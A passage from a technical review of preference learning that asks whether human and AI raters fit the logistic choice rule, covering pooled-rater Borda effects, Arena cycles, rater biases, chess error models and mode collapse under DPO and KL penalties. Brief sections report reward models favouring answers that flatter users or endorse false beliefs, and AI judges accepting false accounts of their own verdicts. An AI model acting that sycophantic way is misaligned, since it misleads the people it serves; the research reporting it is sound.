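| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

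These causes are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the answers and didn't ask the raters again. Raters might disagree about two answers of different lengths because they have different but stable tastes, or because they have no firm view about length and decide differently each time. The table shows what raters may have disagreed about, but not how much of the disagreement would remain if they were asked again.

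### When consistent people look inconsistent together

Pooled data can violate the rule when there are stable differences between raters, even if each rater follows it exactly. Suppose two groups of equal size rate answers a, b and c with s = 1. For group 1, a is better than b by 4, and b and c are equally good. For group 2, a and b are equally good, and b is better than c by 4.

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled choices | Best single fit |
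|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 98% | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| b over c | 50% | 98% | 74% | 79% |
| a over c | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

If 74% of people choose a over b and 74% choose b over c, the rule implies that 89% choose a over c, but 98% do. A single set of rewards fitted to all three comparisons mispredicts each one. Its gap of 1.3 between a and b matches neither group, since the true gap is 4 for one and 0 for the other. A researcher who saw only the pooled choices might conclude that people don't follow the rule.

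#### What the pooled reward represents

Siththaranjan and colleagues show what the fit recovers in such cases. If data are unlimited, all pairs are equally common and each answer can have any reward, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count. This is the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly chosen rival, and it takes its name from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to every reward is zero, so for each answer y

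average of P(y over z) = average of logistic(r(y) − r(z)),

where both averages run over the rivals z. The left side is the Borda count and the right side increases with r(y), so a higher count always means a higher reward. Training with a KL penalty or with DPO then aims to raise the answers' probabilities, relative to the reference policy, in the same order.

A Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable, and it can overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two. The outcome depends on which other answers the engineer included, and Halpern's team warn that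 near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers, can shift the rewards in the same way. Many engineers reduce each pair to its majority vote before fitting, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win instead. Under that voting rule, blue comes first.

The fitted reward can go against a minority's interests under either rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to one user in five and −1 to each of the others. Its average value is 1.2, but at s = 1 only 42% of users choose the answer that includes it, so the fitted reward favours leaving it out.

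Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average value from anonymous comparisons alone. Pooling different people's comparisons is harmless if the differences between people act like independent random errors with the same distribution for every answer. A taste for brevity doesn't act like that, because it lowers the value of all long answers together. Pooling also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best pretended to like red least, blue would win.

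In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with DPO on simulated dialogues that reflected the spread of opinion in a country. The margin in favour of the chosen answer grew when that answer expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling for the rarest opinions. Much of this is arithmetic, since a model that favours one answer in a pair more must favour the other less, whoever prefers it. The experiment illustrates the effect of pooling people's preferences, but it used no real raters, so it can't show how often pooling disadvantages real minorities.

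### Do raters' preferences run in circles?

Cyclic choices look like a clear violation of the rule, but ordinary noise also produces them. If a is better than b by 1 and b is better than c by 1, a person who follows the rule at s = 1 will produce a cycle about 13% of the time. The rule does require the two possible directions to be equally common:

P(a over b) × P(b over c) × P(c over a) = P(b over a) × P(c over b) × P(a over c).

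In the pooled example, where a different rater makes each comparison, cycles in one direction are nearly seven times as common as cycles in the other. The direction of cycles is therefore a better test than their number.

The largest body of human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists models from an early Arena dataset whose win rates violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Isolated examples don't show how common such violations are, or whether chance alone would produce as many among so many possible triples. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined triples in which one model won most of its votes against a second, and the second won most of its votes against a third. The fitted Bradley-Terry ranking kept all three in that order 77% of the time. The exceptions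 could include genuine cycles, but also chance results between evenly matched models with few votes.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), the most direct test of Luce's axiom on these votes, finds that the axiom fails in a way that depends on how similar the models are. Allowing for cycles, by contrast, hardly improved predictions of votes left out of the fit. The similarity effect could arise within a single vote, as with the duplicate buses in Debreu's objection, or because voters have different tastes for features that related models share. Arena data can't distinguish these explanations. The results also concern whole models, averaged over many prompts, whereas preference learning assigns rewards to individual answers.

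There is less evidence of cycles among individual answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on several hundred cyclic preferences, which it constructs by changing the criterion between comparisons. For instance, one answer might beat a second on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness. Raters who switched criteria this way would produce real cycles, but the dataset doesn't show that raters do this. A good test would have the same people compare three answers to one prompt in every pairing, several times.

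### Do strength ratings and model probabilities match people's choices?

If the rule holds, an answer that people call "much better" should have higher log-odds of winning than one they call "slightly better". The HelpSteer2-Preference raters scored each answer's helpfulness before they compared the two. The average strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness. Raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so their comparisons reflected differences that the scores did not.

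This high correlation doesn't test the rule, because both ratings came from the same people in the same task. A test would compare the strength some raters reported with the share of other raters who chose the same answer. The repeat choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give a rough idea of what such a test might find. If people answered independently each time, with the same reliability within each category, "much better" would correspond to log-odds of about 1.7 and "slightly better" to about 0.9. Ten people are too few to show whether that spacing is typical.

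Zhang's team measured how strongly reward models favour one answer over the other on pairs where the raters' views were known. They trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and recorded the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

| Raters' view of the pair | Model trained on majority labels | Model trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
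| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% |

They conclude that reward models are too decisive when people disagree. The model trained on majority labels is too confident about ties. But the table also shows underconfidence, since 67% is low for pairs on which nobody rejected the favoured answer. The figures for ties are high partly because a model's probability for its own favourite can never fall below 50%. The reward models mostly seem to distinguish poorly between easy and contested pairs. A full calibration test would collect all the pairs to which a model gives, say, 70%, and check whether 70% of new raters agree.

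Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, can't replace that test. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's average reward gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 33%. Both figures depend on the network as well as the labels, so neither translates directly into a noise scale for people.

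### Pulls that no temperature can represent

If raters consistently favour one of two equally good answers, changing s can't account for that bias, so the fitted reward will include it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such effects in 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train popular reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, equivalent to a reward bonus of 0.64 at s = 1. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a bonus of 0.18. These figures may overstate the effect of the features themselves, since an answer with a list may also be better in other ways.

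The researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive correlation with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). Reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time.

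A model can favour structure more often than people do without learning a larger bonus for it. Suppose it learns a bonus of exactly 0.64, which corresponds to people choosing the structured answer 65.5% of the time. It will then score the structured answer higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers, so an algorithm that picks the highest-scoring answer will always choose it.

Raters may also favor answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define rater bias on prompts that contain a false belief as the average log-odds of choosing an answer that endorses the belief over one that corrects it. Because this averages log-odds instead of percentages, one pair in which 99% of people prefer the correction outweighs eleven in which 60% prefer the endorsement. They didn't measure the raters' bias directly. When they scored sample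 answers with public reward models, the endorsements had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. In the experiment by Bharadwaj's team, people chose the flattering version only about half the time.

The order of the answers seems to have little effect on which one people prefer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second answer also tended to get higher helpfulness scores, so it may have been preferred because it was better.

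The effects of confidence and familiar wording on ratings are harder to isolate than the effect of lists, because confident answers are often correct and familiar phrases are often clear. In principle, a preference for familiar text would add a bonus that grows with the probability the reference model assigns to an answer. Training would then favour answers the model was already likely to write, which would make its output less varied. Measuring the bonus would require pairs of answers that people consider equally correct and clear but that differ in how predictable they are.

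### Are AI judges more consistent?

AI judges now supply many preference labels, though no good estimate of their share exists. Two studies found that these judges often agree with one another more than people do.

| Study | Between people | Between people and AI | Between AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP*, chatbot answers | nearly 80% | about 80% to 90% | over 90% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover*, research ideas | 44% | 64% to 65% | 82% |

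AI judges may share the same biases, so higher agreement doesn't prove better judgement. In the experiment with rewritten answers, they chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did. Their agreement also isn't always high. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed on 78% of comparisons, and they agreed least when the answers came from two models of the same family. This fits the rule's prediction that closer options are harder to separate. Order can also change an AI judge's verdict. When *Distill, Debate, Discover* reversed the order of two research ideas, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on their significance and clarity only 72% to 76% of the time.

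Researchers have counted cycles among AI judges more systematically than among human raters. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), three models compared long answers to questions and violated transitivity at rates of 4.7% (GPT-4o), 12.2% (Llama-4) and 15.3% (Gemini-2.5). *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of all triples, or in 50% of those whose first two choices form a chain. Since noise under the logistic rule can produce a rate of 13%, these figures don't refute the rule unless the judges give the same verdicts every time. If they do, the cycles aren't noise, and no set of rewards can reproduce them.

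An AI judge's stated preference can also depend on the rest of the conversation. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, but some seem to have relied on rereading their own explanation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time when it had given only its choice, and 1.5% of the time when its reasoning was still in the conversation.

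AI judges have particular trouble when the right answer depends on who is asking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model given users' stored facts predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it favoured personalised answers much more often than the users did. Users' inconsistency doesn't explain the low accuracy, because a perfect predictor would have been right about 85% of the time if their repeat choices were independent. A simple logistic model trained on other users' choices was right 72.8% of the time.

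## Do skilled people choose like noisy optimisers?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed person is an expert whose actions scatter around the best ones, as in the maximum causal entropy model. CPL similarly assumes that raters know how good each action was and err only at random. In most tasks nobody can check these assumptions, because nobody knows the best action. Chess is an exception because the goal is clear, computers play far better than people, and websites have recorded millions of games by players of known skill.

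### Mistakes in solved endgames

Computers have solved every chess position with six or fewer pieces. For each legal move, a lookup table called a tablebase gives the result if both sides then play perfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these tables to find blunders, meaning moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They studied 24.6 million positions from amateur games, most of them very fast, on an internet chess server, and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players.

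They call the share of legal moves that are blunders a position's blunder potential, q. Suppose a player is k times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The blunder rate is then

q / (k(1 − q) + q).

The best fit is k ≈ 15 for the amateurs and k ≈ 100 for the tournament players. The model is the Boltzmann rule with two levels of reward and k = exp(gap/s), so the gap between the levels is 2.7 times the noise scale s for amateurs and 4.6 times for tournament players.

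| Blunder potential | Predicted blunder rate, amateurs | Predicted blunder rate, tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

The real curves have roughly this shape, so one noise scale per group describes average error rates quite well. The formula also accounts for the surprising result that players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 90% than amateurs rated 1200 did at 30%.

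Difficulty was also the strongest predictor when Anderson and colleagues tried to predict individual blunders. In a dataset where half the moves were blunders, features of the position predicted whether a move was a blunder with 75% accuracy. The players' ratings alone gave 55% accuracy and the time left on the clock gave 53%, and adding either to the position features did not improve accuracy. Ratings mattered more when the researchers held the exact position fixed, raising accuracy to 62%.

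Blunder rates in some fixed positions contradict the noise model. If stronger players differ only in having a smaller s, they should blunder less in every position. But in several of the most common endgames, players of all ratings blundered about equally often, and in others the stronger players blundered more. The player already had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so these blunders weren't deliberate gambles. Perhaps stronger players share a rule of thumb that fails in these positions, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

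### Predicting moves from an engine's values

With more pieces on the board, researchers rely on chess engines, programs that estimate the value of each move in units of a pawn. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, had an engine evaluate up to 50 moves per position in games between players of similar rating. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, and the best move has probability p₁, their model gives the worse move the probability

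p = p₁^exp((δ/s)^c).

Here s acts as the noise scale, and c controls how the size of an error affects its frequency. The fitted c stayed close to one half, while s was smaller for stronger players.

The plain Boltzmann rule would instead make each probability proportional to exp(−δ/s). Regan and Haworth report that raising p₁ to a power worked better than using proportional shares, and this has a consequence they don't discuss. In their model, the log-odds of the best move over another are

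log(1/p₁) × [exp((δ/s)^c) − 1].

These log-odds depend on p₁, and therefore on the other moves available, which violates Luce's axiom. For example, if the best move has a probability of 25% instead of 50%, the same gap produces twice the log-odds.

The engine's units also don't match the players' reward. Players cared less about losing a pawn when one side was already ahead, so Regan and Haworth put values on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, losing a pawn counts as 0.69 in a level position but only 0.29 for a player already two pawns behind. This makes sense if players care about winning, because another pawn matters less once the game is nearly decided.

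Even with these adjustments, the model badly mispredicted how often players chose the engine's first move when Regan and Haworth fitted s and c by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded moves as probable as possible. With thousands of moves per group, a correct model would have got this about right. Regan and Haworth used a different fitting method instead, but reward models and DPO normally rely on maximum likelihood.

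### Networks trained on human games

Regan's model gives the engine's best move the highest probability, whatever the player's rating. Changing s therefore can't improve the model's top prediction, which is right only as often as people play the engine's move.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often chess engines chose the same moves as people playing online. Stockfish matched the players' moves 33% to 41% of the time, depending on how deeply it searched. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached at most 46%. They then trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict human moves instead of good ones, each on 12 million games from one rating range. Each network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from, where it predicted 51% to 53% of moves correctly.

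The noisy-optimiser model looks better for stronger players. Stockfish at its deepest setting matched the moves of players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100. But *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* compared players with an engine of similar strength and found that departing from the engine's choices sometimes led to better results, so these departures aren't always errors.

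Later networks have widened the gap. *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels with one network, and Allie (2025) processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared all of these on 884,049 positions from fast online games.

| Model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
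| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

These networks show that people's moves aren't just random deviations from the engine's best move. The networks' scores reflect what people tend to play, so a tempting mistake can score higher than the best move. As with the language model Centaur, the networks' success isn't evidence for or against the exponential formula itself.

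Maia's predictions also improved by about 3 percentage points when it was given the previous twelve moves. Apart from a few rules about castling, pawn captures and repetition, the best move in chess depends only on the current position. If errors were independent noise, earlier moves would add almost nothing to predictions about a player whose skill was already known. Earlier moves help because, as Monroe and colleagues note, players form plans and reveal weaknesses.

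### When people repeat their mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If A is worse by 1 and s = 1, the logistic rule gives four days of A a probability of only 0.5%. On the fifth day it still gives B a probability of 73%, but most people would bet on A.

Their alternative assumes that a person chooses a whole policy π, which covers every situation, instead of making a fresh noisy choice each time. The probability of a policy is

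P(π) ∝ μ(π) × exp(expected reward of π / s),

where μ is a starting weight that favours policies which nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. An observer updates this distribution after each action. If two routes are equally good, the weight that Laidlaw and Dragan use implies an 86% chance that someone will repeat the route they took yesterday. Under ordinary Boltzmann rationality, the chance is 50%.

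They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The observer knew the reward and had to predict each player's next action. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, although it was not trained on any human games beforehand.

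The comparison exaggerates the failure of Boltzmann rationality, because most recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. A model that ignored the reward seemed accurate just by predicting that people would stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, Boltzmann rationality improved but still did worse than the other two. They also set its temperature to the highest value at which the model could still score points in the game, instead of fitting it to human play. A fitted temperature might have narrowed the gap.

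Consistent errors change how much evidence a set of choices provides. If a person walks by route A four times, all four walks may reflect one habit rather than four separate signs that the person prefers it.

### When people stop thinking too soon

In chess, as with phone plans, people make more errors when the difference in value between options is harder to see. A checkmate in one move and a checkmate in eight are worth the same, but players miss the checkmate in eight far more often.

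*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) therefore models a person as running a search that stops early, after a number of steps called the budget. It infers a distribution of budgets for each group of people by finding which stopping points best explain the group's choices.

In simulated mazes, this model predicted 44% of actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. That is a weak test, because the simulated agents searched exactly as the model assumed. For chess, Jacob and colleagues added a search over possible continuations to a network trained on human moves.

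| Chess model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 42.06% |
| Same search budget for everyone | 43.64% |
| Another search setting, fitted by rating | 43.77% |
| Search budget, fitted by rating | 44.17% |

The other search setting controls how much the search relies on the network's initial assessment, so this experiment didn't test the budget model against Boltzmann noise. Fitting budgets by rating improved on a fixed budget by only half a percentage point. The fitted budgets were more informative because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed.

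Results were similar over 46,994 rounds of a language game in which a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of times the speaker reasoned about how a listener would understand the words. With players grouped by skill, the budget model was right 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model (82.7% against 83.5%). Its budgets were again plausible, as the weakest players seemed to use words literally while stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would understand them.

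Limited search can't fully explain human errors in chess, because shallow engines don't play like weak people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the strongest versions of Stockfish best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including players they would easily beat. The search that Jacob and colleagues used starts from human habits, which may be why it helped.

### Choosing a move and judging one

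All these studies observed people acting, whereas preference data record people's judgments, which can be more or less accurate than their actions. A player who overlooks a winning sacrifice may recognise it at once when it is shown next to a duller move. A weak player may reject a master's best move because they don't see its point. A noise scale fitted to someone's play therefore need not describe their comparisons.

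Anderson and colleagues came closest to testing judgement. In an online quiz, they showed people two endgame positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had blundered. Across about 6,000 answers, the 720 participants were right 69% of the time, and the researchers' model 79%. The model relied mostly on blunder potential, which it got from a tablebase, while participants had to work it out themselves. The participants' guesses were harder to predict than the blunders.

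The quiz shows that people who know chess can be mediocre at spotting where others go wrong. Participants didn't judge which of two moves was better, as people do when labelling a preference dataset, and the quiz didn't measure how well they played. Endgames would suit a study of both skills well, because researchers could check the answers against a tablebase. Players could choose a move in one session and compare two moves from the same position in another.

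### How far does one temperature go?

A single temperature per expert predicts how often they will err much better than which errors they will make. Chess organisers use predictions of how often players will err to catch cheats. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) calls Regan's system the de facto standard for catching them, and the world chess federation, FIDE, uses it. The system adds up the probabilities that a player of a given skill would choose the engine's first move in each position. If each probability is 50% over 100 positions, the expected count is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A player who chooses the engine's first move 70 times is four standard deviations above the expected count, which is roughly the system's threshold for flagging a player.

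A model can match the overall frequencies of players' choices and still predict individual moves badly. In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), Regan describes adding a measure of how a move's apparent value changes as the chess engine looks further ahead. This let the model predict that players would fall into traps, and it matched the overall frequencies of first-choice, second-choice and lower-ranked moves five to ten times more closely than before. But in one well-known position, it gave almost no chance to a move that 94 of 911 players had chosen. The simpler model had given that move 7.5%, close to the actual 10%.

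Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting the temperature vary with the situation. This could represent some positions being harder than others. The model still couldn't predict that most players would fall for a particular trap, because the best move remains the most likely one at any positive temperature.

The temperature may also change as a person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case mathematically. If an observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero, they can eventually identify good actions, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better one action is than another. An observer can infer those gaps from the person's error rates if the person's estimates of value converge on the truth and their choices follow the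 Boltzmann rule with a known temperature.

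## Does the assumption cause overconfidence and mode collapse in language models?

After preference training, language models often give much the same answer every time, even when many answers would be acceptable, which researchers call mode collapse. The models also tend to become overconfident, for example by assigning 95% probability to answers that are right only 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy form of the best policy predicts at least part of this behaviour.

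The prediction follows from DPO's odds formula, in which the trained model's odds equal the reference odds multiplied by the human odds raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the formula's results for two answers, A and B, that the reference model writes equally often.

| People who prefer A | Model writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
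| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

These are the probabilities at the exact optimum when the choice model fits people perfectly, so more comparisons or longer training would bring a model closer to them. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model has the same optimum. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the result for two answers and note that engineers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, the range of the last two columns.

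This sharpening comes from a regularisation strength λ far below the annotator noise scale s. The logistic choice rule doesn't cause it by itself, since at β = 1 the same rule produces a model that matches people's choices exactly. Removing the regularisation penalty altogether would make the problem worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a policy that only maximises reward always gives the majority's favourite, even if the majority is 51%.

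The table shows the objective's optimum, but training can also stop well short of it, as it did in Kruzhilov's runs with very small β.

### One weight with two jobs

The KL penalty equals the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), minus the policy's own entropy. The cross-entropy is high when the policy writes text that is improbable under the reference model. Engineers keep the penalty's weight, λ, small so that the model can move away from its reference, but this also weakens the incentive for variety.

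Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. It maximises

expected reward + λ₁ × entropy − λ₂ × cross-entropy.

With s = 1, the best policy for two answers satisfies

policy odds = (reference odds)^(λ₂/λ₁) × (human odds)^(1/λ₁).

Equal weights give the usual formula. Suppose again that the reference model writes B four times as often as A, while 75% of people prefer A. The best policy writes A 43% of the time if λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, and 99.99% of the time if both are 0.1. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, it writes A 72% of the time, close to the 75% of people who prefer it. Slocum and colleagues also derive a version of the DPO loss with two weights, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

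The ratio λ₁/λ₂ acts as a temperature on whole answers, whereas the usual temperature setting in language models applies to each token (a word or part of a word) separately. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 70% of the time and then picks the better of two endings 60% of the time, while "No" has only one ending. The better "Yes" answer has a probability of 42% and the "No" answer 30%. A token temperature of 2 changes these to 33% and 40%, which reverses their order. A whole-answer temperature of 2 changes them to 38% and 32%, which preserves it.

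To measure diversity, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine pairs. On six of them, it also beat every other sampling method they tried.

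Whether Soft Preference Learning improved problem solving depended on the difficulty of the problems. The researchers sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where committing to the most likely method works well. On the hardest GSM8K problems, more varied attempts were more likely to include a correct one. With 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised token temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

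These gains didn't require matching human proportions. With λ₂ = 0.1, matching them requires λ₁ = 1, which gives a whole-answer temperature of 10. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between equal weights and this setting, because quality fell when the entropy weight was too high.

### When the reference model already has a favourite

A larger λ prevents sharpening but makes the trained model keep more of the reference model's preferences. If the reference model writes B 99 times as often as A and 80% of people prefer A, then at λ = 1 the best policy writes A only 4% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model almost never gives one of the answers, regardless of people's preferences.

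They looked for such imbalances in two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by sampling pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, which would make the finding less alarming than it sounds. A long answer may have a tiny probability because the model could have phrased the same opinion in thousands of ways.

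Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty that makes the policy match the reward model's proportions, π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). They prove that, apart from less important terms, this penalty must be −log π(y), whose average is the entropy. This gives the same objective as Soft Preference Learning with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.

This objective would fail for language if used alone, because most possible token strings are gibberish and an entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over them. The practical version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and applies the usual KL penalty to the rest.

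The researchers measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities for two answers and those of the reward model. At λ = 1, preference matching reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The match was still poor, since a model that always chose one answer from a pair would have a divergence of 1.57 if the reward model gave that answer a probability of 21%.

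It is also unclear whether the output became more varied. On Llama-2-7B, the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens, while the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. These entropies appear to be per-token averages, so the longer answers could still have more total entropy, but the reported figures aren't evidence of greater variety.

Xiao and colleagues also claim that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence would not remove the reference model's influence. When people have no preference between two answers, every f-divergence penalty multiplies both answers' reference probabilities by the same factor, so an answer that starts four times as likely as the other stays four times as likely.

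However, using a forward KL penalty instead can reduce the sharpening. If two answers start out equally likely, λ = 0.1 and 80% of people prefer one of them, the optimal probability of the majority answer is 96.5% instead of 99.9999%. For a 60% majority, it is 89% instead of 98.3%. Both forward KL optima are still far from the human shares.

### When training aims at a single answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning in general, including tasks with no human raters. For any two answers, the best policy satisfies

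log(policy odds) = log(reference odds) + (reward gap)/λ.

If λ is small, the relative probability of two answers depends mostly on the gap between their rewards. With λ = 0.001, which they describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other if the two started out equally likely.

If the rewards are equal, as when every correct solution to a mathematics problem earns 1, the last term disappears and λ has no effect on the odds. A correct solution that starts out 15 times rarer than another is still 15 times rarer at the optimum, even if engineers weaken the penalty to let the model move further from its original behavior.

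Answers that differ in both reward and reference probability end up equally likely at only one value of λ. In a simulated example, the first answer had a reward of 0.75, and the second had a reward of 1 but was 6.7 times rarer under the reference. According to the formula, the two are equally likely at λ = 0.25/log 6.7, or 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the first answer at λ = 0.15 and the second at λ = 0.10.

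GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. It picks a threshold for a good answer and, among the answers above it, takes the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor z. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + λ × log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

When this reward goes into the formula for the best policy, π_ref(y) cancels, so all good answers are equally likely. At λ = 0.01, a good answer 15 times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of only 0.027.

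In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter language model earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2". In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model collapsed to writing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often and earned as much reward as the ordinary runs.

A second test used creative requests from real chat logs. The table compares MARA with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. A reward model not used in training scored the answers.

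| Training | Reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the reward. With the forward penalty, it probably also increased the number of distinct answers, though the standard errors for that count are about 0.25. It did not recover the semantic diversity that the model lost in training. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than a leading method (6,834 against 6,569), with similar structural variety.

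### Other causes of collapse

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reference model is four times as likely to produce one as the other. A difference in quality can't explain any change in those odds, so comparing the answers also helps separate the effect of the penalised objective from other explanations.

| Explanation | Odds after training |
|---|---|
| Best policy under a KL penalty | 4 to 1 |
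| The same, with raters who also reward familiar text | Above 4 to 1, for example 16 to 1 |
| Gradient training on expected reward alone | Keep rising as training continues |

#### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the preference data, arguing that annotators systematically favour familiar text. If this taste adds a bonus of ρ × log π_ref(y) to each answer's reward, the best policy is proportional to

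π_ref(y)^(1 + ρ/λ) × exp(r(y)/λ),

where r is the reward without the bonus. If ρ equals λ, the reference odds are squared, which turns 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. A small λ makes even a weak taste for familiar text important.

The paper's remedy is to ask the model for several possible answers along with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this usually works no better than asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions, with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for all of them at once and 87.2% with the best version of the request for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

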